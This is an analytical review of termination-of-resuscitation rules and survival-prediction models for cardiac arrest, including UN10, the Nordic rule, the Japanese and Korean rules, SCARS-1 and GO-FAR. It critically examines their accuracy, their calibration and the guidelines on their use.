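The UN10 rule flags a patient if the arrest was unwitnessed (U), the first heart rhythm was non-shockable (N), and spontaneous circulation did not return within 10 minutes of the first chest compressions (10). "Unwitnessed" means that nobody saw the arrest, either in person or on a monitor. A non-shockable rhythm is either asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity, or pulseless electrical activity.

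Carl van Walraven and colleagues derived the UN10 rule in 1999 and tested it at a single hospital in 2001. *Reexamination of the UN10 Rule to Discontinue Resuscitation During In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Petek, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) applied it to registry records from 716 US hospitals from 2000 to 2016.

| Dataset | Overall survival | Flagged by UN10 | Survivors among flagged patients | Share of all survivors flagged |
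|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation, 1999 | 9.6% | 119 of 1,077 | 0 | 0 of 103 |
| One hospital, 2001 | 15.0% | 269 of 2,181 | 3 (1.1%) | 3 of 327 (0.9%) |
| US registry, 2019 | 19.4% | 15,838 of 96,509 | 1,005 (6.3%) | 1,005 of 18,713 (5.4%) |

Of the 1,005 missed survivors in the registry, 754 left hospital with good brain function, or 4.8% of everyone the rule flagged. Petek and colleagues estimated brain function for the 15% of survivors with no recorded score. Under the threshold formula, stopping at a 6.3% chance of survival is justified only if the team values a survival at less than about 15 times the harm of a failed attempt.

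The early results were less reassuring than they looked, because zero survivors in 119 is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 2.5%. But small samples can't explain a rise to 6.3%. If that had been the true rate all along, the chance of all 119 patients dying would have been less than 1 in 2,000, and there should have been about 17 survivors among the flagged patients in the 2001 study, not 3.

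Higher overall survival explains only a little of the change. If the rule had stayed as accurate as it was in 2001, the rise in overall survival from 15.0% to 19.4% would have raised survival among flagged patients from 1.1% to about 1.5%. Most of the change occurred because the rule wrongly flagged a larger share of survivors, more than one in 20 in the registry compared with fewer than one in 100 in 2001.

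Petek and colleagues suggest that changes in practice since the original studies may be responsible. Treatment has changed, for example with wider monitoring of end-tidal CO2, the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. The use of DNACPR orders has also changed, and if more frail patients now have them, the people who still receive CPR after an unwitnessed arrest will be healthier than those who received it in the 1990s. This seems plausible, but the registry analysis can't separate it from the effect of better treatment. Differences between hospitals may also matter. An unwitnessed arrest could have happened ten seconds or half an hour before anyone found the patient, so the same criterion may select different patients in a hospital where nurses check the beds more often.

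Petek and colleagues' choice of patients doesn't explain the gap either. They left out 5,355 people on whom teams gave up within ten minutes. Even if all of these had met the other two criteria and counted as flagged deaths, survival among flagged patients would still have been 4.7%. The 2001 hospital also doesn't appear to have given up unusually early. Its resuscitation attempts lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 22.5 in the registry.

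Petek and colleagues don't know whether some of the registry hospitals were already using UN10. If they were, some of the deaths among flagged patients happened because staff followed the rule and stopped resuscitation, and the true figure would be worse than 6.3%. Petek and colleagues conclude that UN10 isn't accurate enough to justify stopping, though it might serve as one consideration among several.

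The rule's early reputation rested on results that looked excellent. Relias Media's *In-Hospital CPR*, a commentary on the 2001 study, reports that the rule predicted survival with 99% sensitivity, meaning it flagged only 1% of survivors for stopping resuscitation. This figure was based on 327 survivors at one community teaching hospital.

### The Nordic rule

In January 2025 a research team published a new set of rules based on national registries from Denmark, Sweden and Norway. The team began with six facts that staff would know at the bedside: the patient's age, the first heart rhythm, whether anyone witnessed the arrest, whether the patient was on a monitor, whether it happened in intensive care, and how long CPR had lasted. Combining these in every possible way produced 53,864 candidate rules. (Six facts presumably yield so many because age and duration can each have many different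 cut-offs.)

The researchers tested the candidate rules on 9,863 Danish arrests from 2017 to 2022. They looked for rules with a false-positive rate below 1% that also flagged more than 10% of patients, since a rule that rarely applies is of little use. They judged five rules suitable for clinical use and tested them on 12,781 Swedish and 1,308 Norwegian arrests.

When 53,864 rules are compared on one dataset, a few will look good by luck. Testing the best ones in another country is the right safeguard, and all five performed similarly in the three registries. However, most of the evidence for the rules comes from Sweden. If the best rule flagged 11% of the Norwegian patients, that would be only about 144 people, and even if none of them survived, the true survival rate could still be about 2%.

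The best rule, the Nordic one, flags a patient if the arrest was unwitnessed and unmonitored, the first rhythm was asystole, and CPR has lasted at least ten minutes. It flags 110 of every 1,000 arrests. UN10 already counts an arrest seen on a monitor as witnessed, so the Nordic rule differs mainly in excluding patients with pulseless electrical activity.

The rule's reported false-positive rate is 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 0.9%), but accounts of the study disagree about what this is a percentage of. The abstract describes it as 6 wrong predictions per 1,000 cases, which suggests the denominator is all arrests. NEJM Clinician describes the 1% limit as a limit on survival among flagged patients, and The Pulse, a hospital newsletter, likewise reports that 0.5% of patients who met all four criteria survived for 30 days. In ordinary statistical usage, though, a stopping rule's false-positive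 rate is the share of survivors it flags.

The width of the confidence interval helps decide between these readings, because the same percentage is less certain in a small group than in a large one. The table shows what each reading would mean if 25% of patients survive, and the interval it should produce in a registry the size of Denmark's.

| 0.6% of whom? | Missed survivors per 1,000 arrests | Survival among flagged patients | Expected 95% interval around 0.6% |
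|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 6 | 5.5% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| All survivors | 1.5 | 1.4% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Flagged patients | 0.7 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.1% |

The published interval matches the ordinary statistical meaning, a percentage of all survivors. On that reading, the rule flags fewer than 1% of survivors, but about 1.4% of the patients it flags would survive. It would therefore pass one of ILCOR's two 1% tests and probably fail the other. This isn't conclusive, because an interval calculated from all three registries pooled would fit NEJM Clinician's reading instead. However, NEJM Clinician's summary is imprecise. It describes the researchers as using "hundreds" of patient characteristics, when they considered six.

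Even a survival rate of 1.4% among flagged patients would be a large improvement on UN10's 6.3%. The two rates come from different countries, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from requiring asystole. Applying the Nordic rule to the US registry would help settle that.

Michael Stocker, who reviewed the study for the medical summary service JournalFeed, points out that the rule was poor at predicting whether the heart would restart. Some flagged patients must therefore have regained a heartbeat but died within 30 days. Some may have died because doctors later withdrew life-sustaining treatment, which would make the rule's prediction partly self-fulfilling. Stocker also doubts that Nordic results will transfer readily to the United States, but he would still consult the rule when deciding whether stopping is justified.

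According to the American College of Surgeons' *Study Examines Termination of Resuscitation Rules* (2025), Richman, Inouye and Wang called for more validation in other regions in an editorial accompanying the study, and agreed that using the rule would reduce the risk of stopping too early. For example, a team that would have stopped after eight minutes might wait longer if it treated an unmet criterion as a reason to continue.

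The Pulse draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that doctors could stop after 10 minutes instead of an average of 20. The rule could have both effects, on different patients. But it was designed to identify patients who are almost certain to die, and not meeting it is only a weak sign that a patient will survive. If 25% of patients survive overall, about 72% of those who don't meet the rule will still die, so a team needs some other way to decide when to stop resuscitating them.

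### Rules for emergency department doctors

Emergency departments also have to decide whether to stop resuscitation when an ambulance arrives with CPR still in progress. This happens often in Japan and South Korea, where crews seldom or never stop CPR at the scene. These patients collapsed outside hospital, so their odds of survival are worse than those of patients on a ward.

The Japanese rule of 2013 flags a patient if no bystander saw the collapse, the first rhythm was non-shockable and there was no ROSC before arrival. Its developers later judged that it flagged too many survivors. Goto, Funada and colleagues (2022), in *Termination-of-resuscitation rule in the emergency department*, built a stricter version from the records of 231,363 Japanese adults. They used recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients into subgroups with different survival rates, to look for a group with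 survival below 1%. The new rule flags a patient only if the arrest was unwitnessed, the rhythm was asystole, the crew gave more than 20 minutes of CPR and there was no ROSC before arrival.

They then compared the two Japanese rules with two Korean ones, KoCARC 1 and KoCARC 3, on another 234,294 patients:

| Rule | Patients flagged | Survivors among flagged patients | Share of all survivors flagged |
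|---|---|---|---|
| Original Japanese rule | 143,033 | 1,540 (1.1%) | 10.5% |
| KoCARC 1 | 143,567 | 656 (0.5%) | 4.5% |
| KoCARC 3 | 125,157 | 544 (0.4%) | 3.7% |
| Revised Japanese rule | 65,104 | 137 (0.2%) | 0.9% |

Only the revised rule keeps both percentages below 1%, and it does so by flagging fewer than half as many people as the original. KoCARC 1 flags almost the same number of patients as the original but misses fewer than half as many survivors. Much of this difference is probably because KoCARC 1 requires asystole, whereas the original also accepts pulseless electrical activity. However, KoCARC 1 also leaves out patients who collapsed in front of a crew or received a shock. The result supports the Nordic researchers' choice of asystole.

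The original criteria did much worse in three Korean hospitals. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Outcomes and Applicability of Emergency Department Termination-of-Resuscitation Rules in Super-Elderly Patients*, found that 21 of 545 flagged patients survived (3.9%), 7 of them with good brain function. Those 21 were about a quarter of the study's 80 survivors. The figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded patients if they or their families had refused temperature management, a treatment given after the heart restarts, and some of those patients probably died.

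Among flagged patients, 2 of 224 aged 80 or over survived (0.9%), compared with 19 of 321 younger patients (5.9%). Park and colleagues argue against stopping on age alone and favour a rule that combines several factors. Their data show that some very old patients survive, but also that the rule that flagged these patients would be unsafe for those under 80. Even for the older group, the confidence interval for survival extends to 3.2%.

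### How guidelines want hospital teams to decide

The European Resuscitation Council's 2021 guidelines allowed stopping rules for all cardiac arrest patients. Raffay and colleagues reversed this in 2025, advising teams not to use them for arrests in hospital. They cite an ILCOR review that found no sufficiently reliable rule for these patients and led to a strong recommendation against using one. They don't discuss the Nordic rule when explaining this advice. An earlier systematic review, *Clinical decision rules for termination of resuscitation during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2021), could not have included the Nordic rule because its literature search ended in July 2020.

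The Nordic study weakens the claim that no reliable rule exists, but it doesn't clearly overturn the advice. About 1.4% of flagged patients would probably survive, and the evidence comes from three neighbouring countries. UN10 also looked nearly perfect until researchers tested it more widely.

Raffay and colleagues want the team to weigh the prognostic factors together, alongside the patient's values and preferences, rather than follow a rule. These factors include how long CPR has lasted, whether the arrest has a reversible cause and whether the patient has responded to advanced treatment. They report that disagreements about stopping are frequent. Before the team stops, someone should summarise the attempt so far, and every member should have a chance to speak. A junior nurse who knows what the patient wanted, or who has noticed a treatable cause, can then object while it is still possible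 to continue. The team should debrief immediately after the attempt.

The guideline does contain something close to a stopping rule. A team may consider stopping if asystole persists through 20 minutes of advanced life support, with no reversible cause and no other clinical reason to continue. This is twice as long as the Nordic rule requires, but the criterion also covers witnessed arrests. Raffay and colleagues don't report how many potential survivors would meet it, so it is hard to compare with the rules they reject.

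Judged by the duration of CPR alone, a patient's chance of survival takes a long time to fall below 1%. *Duration of cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for adults with in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Okubo, Komukai and colleagues, 2024) covers 348,996 US patients. Their chance of survival fell from 22% after one minute of CPR to less than 1% after 39 minutes, according to EMJ's *Longer-Duration Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Does Not Improve Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The EMJ headline goes too far, because patients who respond quickly leave the group early. Those still receiving CPR at 30 minutes were harder to save from the start, so the falling chance of survival doesn't show that continuing is useless for them. The later figures may also be too low, because some teams stopped earlier on patients who might have recovered.

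Persistently low end-tidal CO2 is a stronger sign. Raffay and colleagues cite a 0.5% likelihood of ROSC when end-tidal CO2 is below 10 mmHg after 20 minutes of CPR, but they advise against using this measure alone. They reject several other signs that doctors sometimes rely on, including blood gases and pupil reactions. They also reject cardiac ultrasound, partly because observers often disagree about whether the heart is moving.

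Raffay and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can't reliably predict survival either, that their stopping practices vary widely and that some may stop too soon. A group discussion may catch an individual's mistake, but it doesn't provide an error rate. For ambulance patients, they see rules as a way to ensure that everyone gets a fair chance before a team stops. Under their advice, the only such check for hospital patients is the group discussion.

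Patients can sometimes set their own limits in advance. Raffay and colleagues give the example of a decision that permits CPR with up to three shocks if the rhythm is shockable, but no CPR if it isn't. They report that survival among older hospital patients ranges from 3% to 41% depending on the first rhythm. Such a decision is based on much the same information as a stopping rule, but its threshold is chosen for one person.

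The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, is more favourable to stopping rules in principle. It argues that they can limit bias and spare patients ineffective CPR if they advise stopping only when recovery is extremely unlikely. Health systems should also revise them as treatment and outcomes improve. For example, a hospital that adopted UN10 in 2001 and never checked it again could have gone on assuming that about 1% of flagged patients survived. The chapter explicitly endorses stopping rules only for ambulance services. It advises hospital staff to start CPR unless the patient is known to have refused it or shows signs of irreversible death, and to discuss the goals of treatment soon after admission.

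Relatives have limited power to override a team that wants to stop. Raffay and colleagues want hospitals to offer relatives the chance to be present, supported by a trained staff member, but to leave the decision with the medical team. They worry that distress may prevent relatives from representing the patient's wishes accurately. The American Heart Association holds that doctors need not provide treatment with no potential benefit, but acknowledges that people can disagree about what counts as a benefit. When they disagree, it recommends careful communication and sometimes a time-limited trial of intensive care. If the dispute persists, the hospital should use a formal process, often with an ethics consultation and a route of appeal, though there is no time for this process during CPR.

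Some teams have avoided a dispute with relatives by performing deliberately weak CPR, known as a slow code, so that the family believes the team is still trying to revive the patient. The American Heart Association rejects slow codes because they are deceptive and expose the patient to injury and indignity. A slow code also prevents the family from objecting, because they don't know the team has already decided to stop.

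## Machine-learning models of survival after cardiac arrest

A stopping rule gives the same advice for every patient who meets its criteria, whereas a statistical model can use more facts to estimate each patient's chance of survival. A well-documented example is SCARS-1, the first version of the Swedish Cardiac Arrest Risk Score. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg built it for emergency department doctors treating people who have had a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

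### From registry records to a probability

Hessulf, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning*, used the records of 55,615 adults who received a resuscitation attempt in Sweden between 2010 and 2020. About 11% were alive after 30 days. The researchers linked the national resuscitation registry to hospital, prescription and income records, which gave them 393 candidate factors for each patient, 328 of which were earlier illnesses.

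They trained the model on 60% of the patients, chose cut-offs on another 20% and tested it on the rest. The method that worked best was extreme gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the first rhythm was shockable, and gives each resulting group a score. The first tree makes crude predictions. The software then fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. SCARS-1 has 1,400 trees, each up to ten questions deep, and it shrinks every tree's correction to 1% of its size so that no single tree counts for much. The corrections add up to a total score F, which a standard formula converts into a probability of survival:

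$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives just under 5%.

Deaths outnumber survivors in the registry by about eight to one. Hessulf and colleagues cut this to four to one in the training data so that the model would learn more from the survivors. This doubles the odds of survival in the training data, so the model's estimates would be too high without a correction. They nevertheless report excellent calibration, and they left the proportions unchanged in the test data.

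A model with only the ten strongest of the 393 factors did as well as the full one. The strongest factors included circulation and consciousness on arrival at hospital, the use of adrenaline, the patient's condition when the ambulance came, age, and the time intervals. Earlier illnesses, medication and income mattered much less.

A doctor enters the values in a web app, which takes about 30 seconds, and gets an estimated chance of survival. Hessulf and colleagues want the resuscitation team to weigh this estimate alongside frailty and anything they know of the patient's wishes. The app doesn't advise anyone to stop, so the threshold is the doctor's own and there is no advice to override.

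Doctors could probably use the help. The researchers asked 17 doctors from intensive and cardiac care to estimate the chance of survival in four scenarios, and the answers were off by a factor of up to three. (They have not published the details of this exercise.)

### Inputs that come too late

The group published an update a year later. Sultanian, Lundgren and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, compare survivors with patients who died, using the same 55,615 records:

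| | Survivors | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation on arrival at hospital | 94.8% | 33.5% |
| Shockable first rhythm | 80.0% | 17.2% |
| Asystole as first rhythm | 10.8% | 64.8% |
| Received adrenaline | 35.8% | 84.1% |
| Median time from arrest to CPR | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Mean age | 61 | 70 |

Whether the patient has a circulation on arrival at the hospital is by far the most important factor in the SCARS-1 model, according to University of Gothenburg's *AI supports doctors’ hard decisions on cardiac arrest*. This is known only on arrival, so ambulance crews can't use the model to decide whether to stop resuscitation at the scene. Hessulf and colleagues also say that doctors shouldn't use it on patients who arrive conscious or with a heartbeat, because those patients should always be admitted. The remaining patients, who arrive with CPR still in progress, all have the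 same values for circulation and consciousness, so the model's two strongest factors can't help to tell them apart.

The published percentages imply that the registry contains about 17,600 patients known to have no circulation on arrival. About 300 of them survived, or 1.7%, compared with 39% of those who arrived with a circulation. A doctor who knows only that a patient arrived without a circulation can therefore put the chance of survival at about 1.7%. To be useful, the model has to distinguish the patients in this group who have almost no chance from those who have, say, a one in ten chance.

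Adrenaline is an awkward factor for this purpose because crews give it when the heart hasn't restarted, so its use is largely a sign that the attempt is going badly. If one crew gives it sooner than another would, the patient's estimate may fall although the patient is no worse off. The estimate also doesn't reflect how the attempt goes after arrival, since the entry for circulation on arrival is still "no" after 20 more minutes of CPR in the emergency department.

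Models that don't use late information score lower. *Machine learning pre-hospital real-time cardiac arrest outcome prediction (PReCAP)* describes a model that uses only what crews know before reaching hospital and accounts for elapsed time. Its developers wanted to identify patients whose hearts were likely to restart at the scene, so that crews would stay there and continue resuscitation. They used the records of 157,654 patients in Asia. PReCAP scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for 30-day survival, compared with 0.97 for SCARS-1 on the same scale. The patients and health systems differ, so late information may not explain the whole gap.

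The Gothenburg group's model for in-hospital arrests has a milder form of the same problem. Gupta, Rawshani and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting 30-day survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest*, built it from 25,905 Swedish cases for use when the rescue team arrives, and excluded anything recorded more than 15 minutes after the collapse. But return of spontaneous circulation within 15 minutes is one of its most influential factors, and the median arrival time is three minutes, so a doctor who consults the model on arrival has to leave that entry blank or guess. Machine learning also added little, as the best model scored 0.91 and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.90.

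### What an area under the curve of 0.97 can hide

These scores are areas under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of survivors that the model correctly classifies against the share of deaths that it misclassifies as survivals, at every possible cut-off. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. SCARS-1 has an AUC of 0.97, so when a survivor and a patient who died are picked at random, it gives the survivor the higher estimated chance of survival 97% of the time.

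About 63% of those pairs are easy to rank, going by the percentages above, because the survivor arrived with a circulation and the other patient did not. A doctor deciding whether to stop CPR on arrival needs the model to rank patients who all arrived without one, but only about 3.5% of the pairs consist of two such patients. A model that ranked these pairs at random and every other pair perfectly would still have an AUC of 0.98. So a model with an AUC of 0.97 could be useless for the patients it is intended for. SCARS-1 is probably better than that, since rhythm, age and timing all carry some information, but its overall AUC doesn't show how much better.

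The data also include patients who were never candidates for a decision in the emergency department. More than 40% of patients have no recorded circulation status on arrival, and nearly all of these died, many presumably at the scene. Hessulf and colleagues filled such gaps with estimated values. Sultanian and colleagues dropped this step in the update because estimating missing values makes a model less suited to real conditions, where information is often missing.

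An AUC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. Halving every estimate would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose chance of survival was correctly estimated at 1.8% would now get an estimate of 0.9% and fall below a 1% threshold.

Something like this happened during the development of the update. Hessulf and colleagues had concluded from the AUC that five to ten factors were enough. Sultanian and colleagues found that a version with five factors had an AUC of 0.94 but underestimated survival among patients with a predicted chance of 0% to 10%. This is where decisions to stop are made, and an estimate that is too low there could cost a life. With eight factors the underestimation became negligible, and the AUC was again 0.94. They chose the eight-factor version. (Their abstract credits the small model with 0.96, but that figure belongs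 to versions with 40 factors.)

Sultanian and colleagues argue that the updated model needs no further validation in Sweden because the registry covers nearly every case there. This seems too confident. They tested the model on a random 30% of patients from the same years as the training data, so the test can't show whether it will stay accurate as treatment changes. They do recommend retraining it over time.

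### Working through the 4.6% cut-off

SCARS-1 gives no advice, but its developers did examine how it would perform if a cut-off divided patients into likely survivors and likely deaths. They looked for one with a sensitivity of 95% and found it at a 4.6% chance of survival, where specificity was 89%. These terms are treacherous, because their meaning depends on which outcome counts as "positive". The table applies both readings to 1,000 patients of whom 100 survive, treating everyone below the cut-off as flagged for stopping:

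| "Positive" means | Survivors flagged | Deaths flagged | Survival among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 5 of 100 | 801 of 900 | 0.6% |
| Death | 11 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 1.3% |

Hessulf and colleagues use "positive" to mean survival. They describe their 95% figure as sensitivity for survival, and their positive predictive value of 52% confirms this, because about half of the patients above the cut-off survive. If "positive" meant death, that value would be about 99%. Researchers who study stopping rules would therefore call the 95% figure specificity.

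The results on the final 20% of patients were slightly worse at this cut-off, with 94% sensitivity. They also show how much depends on where the line is drawn. The last column again assumes that 10% of patients survive:

| Cut-off | Share of survivors flagged | Share of deaths flagged | Survival among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 98% | 2.6% |
| 7.9% | 8% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 4.6% | 6% | 89% | 0.7% |

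Classification software usually defaults to a 50% cut-off. As a stopping rule this would be absurd, since it would mean stopping resuscitation for someone with a 49% chance of survival. The 7.9% cut-off maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index weights one percentage point of survivors and one percentage point of deaths equally. With nine deaths for every survivor, that amounts to accepting one missed survivor to avoid nine failed attempts.

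The 4.6% cut-off keeps average survival among flagged patients below 1%, but it falls well short of ILCOR's other standard, which allows a rule to flag no more than 1% of survivors. The low average also hides differences between patients, because someone with a 4.5% estimated chance of survival is flagged along with people who have practically no chance. By the threshold formula, stopping resuscitation on that patient is right only if survival is worth no more than about 21 times the harm of a failed attempt. The researchers chose 4.6% because it gave the sensitivity they wanted, not because of a view about that ratio.

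The cut-off could be much more dangerous for patients who arrive with CPR in progress than these figures suggest. It flags 5% or 6% of all survivors, and about 5% of survivors arrived without a circulation. These two groups may overlap heavily, because patients without a circulation have the lowest estimates. If they do, the cut-off would flag most of the survivors who arrived without a circulation, whom an emergency doctor might still save.

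### A checklist for ambulance crews, chosen by software

Machine learning can also help design a simple rule that needs no computer at the scene. Kajino, Daya and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a prehospital termination of resuscitation (TOR) rule*, used a general-purpose AI program to build such a rule from Japan's national registry. They defined futility as a predicted chance of survival below 1%. They trained a model on 149,425 adults whose hearts had stopped in 2016 or 2017, presumably from a cardiac cause, and tested it on 153,374 from the next two years. Testing on later patients is stricter than the random split in the Swedish studies.

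The model used 11 variables and had an AUC of 0.965 in the later patients. Kajino and colleagues then made a checklist from its four most influential variables. The checklist flags a patient if the heart did not restart before hospital, the crew did not witness the arrest, the patient is over 68 and the rhythm is asystole. The four variables alone had an AUC of 0.952, so the simplification lost little accuracy.

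The rule flagged 80,198 of the later patients, just over half. Of these, 58 (0.07%) were alive with good brain function after a month. The rule's specificity was 99.0%, compared with 95.9% for the three-question universal rule on the same data. The published figures imply that about 5,800 patients recovered well. If so, the universal rule would have flagged roughly 240 of them, four times as many as the new rule. The new rule falls slightly short of ILCOR's 99% standard if the standard applies to the lower end of the confidence interval, which would be about 98.7%.

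Kajino and colleagues set their threshold in terms of survival but counted only patients who recovered with good brain function, so the 58 leave out anyone who lived with severe brain damage. In the Japanese hospital data on the basic rule, nearly eight flagged patients survived for every one who recovered with good brain function. If the ratio were the same here, about 450 of the flagged patients would have survived, or 0.6%. That is still under the 1% limit, but much closer to it than 0.07%. A person who would not want to live with severe brain damage might prefer the original count.

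Much of the improvement probably comes from requiring asystole, which also helped the hospital rules. The age criterion is harder to defend, because two patients with otherwise identical arrests get different advice if one is 68 and the other 69. It would also face the same legal objection in England as Goto 1, an earlier Japanese rule that uses age. Kajino and colleagues call for testing their rule on data from elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

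### A Japanese model in Vietnam

A model can fail badly when it is used in another country. Researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and their collaborators tested a Japanese model that predicts brain recovery after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The model had been trained on 46,918 patients, and they applied it to 243 patients in Vietnam. According to Technology Networks' *AI Tools Help Predict Patient Outcomes in Resource-Limited Settings*, the original model correctly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about 46% of the time, and an adapted version did so about 80% of the time.

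These percentages are AUCs, not shares of patients with a correct forecast. An AUC of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing, so the ranking that worked in Japan had no value in Vietnam. An emergency doctor could not have noticed this from the estimates, which would have looked just as precise.

The researchers adapted the Japanese model by transfer learning. They started with its weights for each factor and adjusted them using local records, with a penalty that discourages large or numerous changes. This makes sense because 243 local patients are too few to build a good model from scratch.

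They are also too few to test one properly. Academic Jobs, a careers site that covered the study, gives the adapted model's AUC as 0.807, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.626 to 0.948, so the true figure could be mediocre or excellent. In Singapore, where the researchers had 15,916 patients, the original model already scored 0.945, and adaptation raised it only to 0.955. A Japanese model may thus need almost no adaptation in one country and be worthless without it in another, and researchers need local data to find out which. SCARS-1 had not been validated outside Sweden when its developers published it, and they advise caution about using it elsewhere.

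### Has anyone tested these models on real decisions?

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a survival model by letting staff use it to stop CPR. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024, including studies of models meant to inform decisions about stopping resuscitation. Fewer than 15% reported any working deployment, and fewer than 5% documented sustained use with an evaluation. Very few reported testing a finished model prospectively, on new patients as they arrived, or on data from elsewhere.

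The randomised trial that Miles and colleagues mention tested whether machine learning could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest during emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* gives its results. Across 169,049 calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with machine-learning support and 90.5% without it. The software alone outperformed dispatchers by 7.5 percentage points (85.0% against 77.5%). The two comparisons evidently count different calls, but they suggest that much of a model's advantage can disappear when people have to act on its output. Mistakes are also less serious here than in predicting survival, because a false alarm may lead to unnecessary CPR, while a false prediction of death may end CPR that was working.

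*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, a newer trial in intensive care, reports that an approved device predicted impending arrests better than conventional scores did. The device does not predict survival after an arrest. The paper proposes no threshold for acting on the device's predictions and says that prospective studies must still determine whether patients benefit.

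Some doctors may already have used SCARS-1 informally. The University of Gothenburg said it was at the research stage and not in hospital guidelines, but that doctors were free to use it. In Healthcare Purchasing News' *Physician decisions on cardiac arrest supported by AI*, Araz Rawshani, who leads the research group, says its answers often confirm views doctors have already reached. If so, the tool will change few decisions, though it may make a team more confident about stopping. Hessulf and colleagues want clinical trials before any such tool enters practice, and Sultanian and colleagues warn that clinical use in Europe requires regulatory approval.

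Sultanian and colleagues would ideally like a randomised trial to confirm that their model is safe, but the trial would have to be very large. If 1.7% of patients who arrive without a circulation survive under ordinary care, and using the model reduced this to 1.2%, about three in ten survivors would be lost. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 18,000 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly the number Sweden's registry recorded in 11 years.

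## Scores used before an arrest to decide on do-not-resuscitate orders

When a doctor discusses a DNACPR order with a patient, the facts that stopping rules depend on, such as the first heart rhythm, are not available. A score for this decision has to rely on the patient's age, illnesses and current condition instead. The best-known is GO-FAR (Good Outcome Following Attempted Resuscitation), which Mark Ebell and colleagues published in 2013. They built it from US registry records of 51,240 patients whose hearts stopped in hospital between 2007 and 2009.

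GO-FAR estimates the chance of leaving hospital alert and able to work and lead a normal life (cerebral performance category 1), not the chance of survival alone. Someone in category 2 is conscious and independent in daily life but may have seizures, memory problems or weakness on one side, and this outcome is classed as a failure in GO-FAR. In the original records, 9,479 patients left hospital alive and 5,329 of them were in category 1, so the other 44% of survivors were grouped with the patients who died.

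### Scoring one patient

*Predicting Outcomes of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Rubins, Kinzie and Rubins, 2019) lists the 13 variables and their points. The right-hand column shows the points for an invented patient, an 82-year-old woman who lives at home and has a clear mind. She has come to hospital with pneumonia, bacteria in her blood, a low oxygen level and poorly working kidneys.

| Variable | Points | Invented patient |
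|---|---|---|
| Normal brain function on admission (category 1) | −15 | −15 |
| Major trauma | 10 | 0 |
| Acute stroke | 8 | 0 |
| Metastatic cancer or any blood cancer | 7 | 0 |
| Bloodstream infection | 7 | 7 |
| Medical diagnosis not involving the heart | 7 | 7 |
| Liver insufficiency | 6 | 0 |
| Came from a skilled nursing facility | 6 | 0 |
| Low blood pressure or poor circulation | 5 | 0 |
| Kidney insufficiency or dialysis | 4 | 4 |
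| Respiratory insufficiency | 4 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1 |
| Age 70–74 / 75–79 / 80–84 / 85 or over | 2 / 5 / 6 / 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

Her total of 14 is at the bottom of the 14-to-23 band, labeled a low chance of a good outcome. In the original data, 1.7% of patients in this band recovered well.

Small changes could put her in a different band. If she were 79, she would score 13 and fall into the average band, where 9.4% recovered well. She would also fall into that band if fluids improved her kidney function overnight, since her score would drop by four points. If the doctor decided that her occasional forgetfulness put her in category 2, she would no longer get the 15-point deduction and would score 29, in the very low band, where 0.9% recovered well. Her real chances presumably don't jump like this between 13 and 14, because each band's figure is an average over patients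 with quite different scores. The judgement about brain function is a bigger worry. It carries more points than any other item, and Rubins and colleagues note that most clinicians rarely use the categories and that reviewers working from records don't always agree on them.

### Later results

Rubins and colleagues applied GO-FAR to 403 arrests at a Minneapolis hospital and compared their results with two Swedish studies, from Stockholm and Skåne. The last column below shows the combined results of all three studies. The original GO-FAR figures cover about 17,200 patients, evidently the part of the registry that the developers set aside for testing.

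| GO-FAR score | Chance of a good outcome | Good outcomes, original data | Good outcomes, three later studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | Very low | 14 of 1,625 (0.9%) | 5 of 124 (4.0%) |
| 14 to 23 | Low | 54 of 3,247 (1.7%) | 9 of 198 (4.5%) |
| −5 to 13 | Average | 869 of 9,293 (9.4%) | 99 of 614 (16%) |
| −15 to −6 | Above average | 839 of 3,053 (27.5%) | 143 of 277 (52%) |

The score still separates patients with good prospects from those with poor ones, but patients in every band did better than the original figures suggest. The difference in the top row is unlikely to be chance, because if the true rate were still 0.9%, a sample of 124 patients would include five or more good outcomes only about once in 200 times. The distinction between "very low" and "low" also disappeared. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*, a meta-analysis, also found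 that across five validation cohorts, good outcomes were 1.62 times as frequent as GO-FAR predicted. The pooled area under the curve was 0.78.

Better treatment may explain part of this, and wider use of DNACPR orders, which may also have affected UN10's results, probably explains some of it too. These orders can also distort the points a score assigns. If most frail people with metastatic cancer already have an order, the cancer patients in the data will be the fitter ones, and the score will understate the risk from cancer. A doctor who then uses the score on a frail patient with cancer will overestimate her chances.

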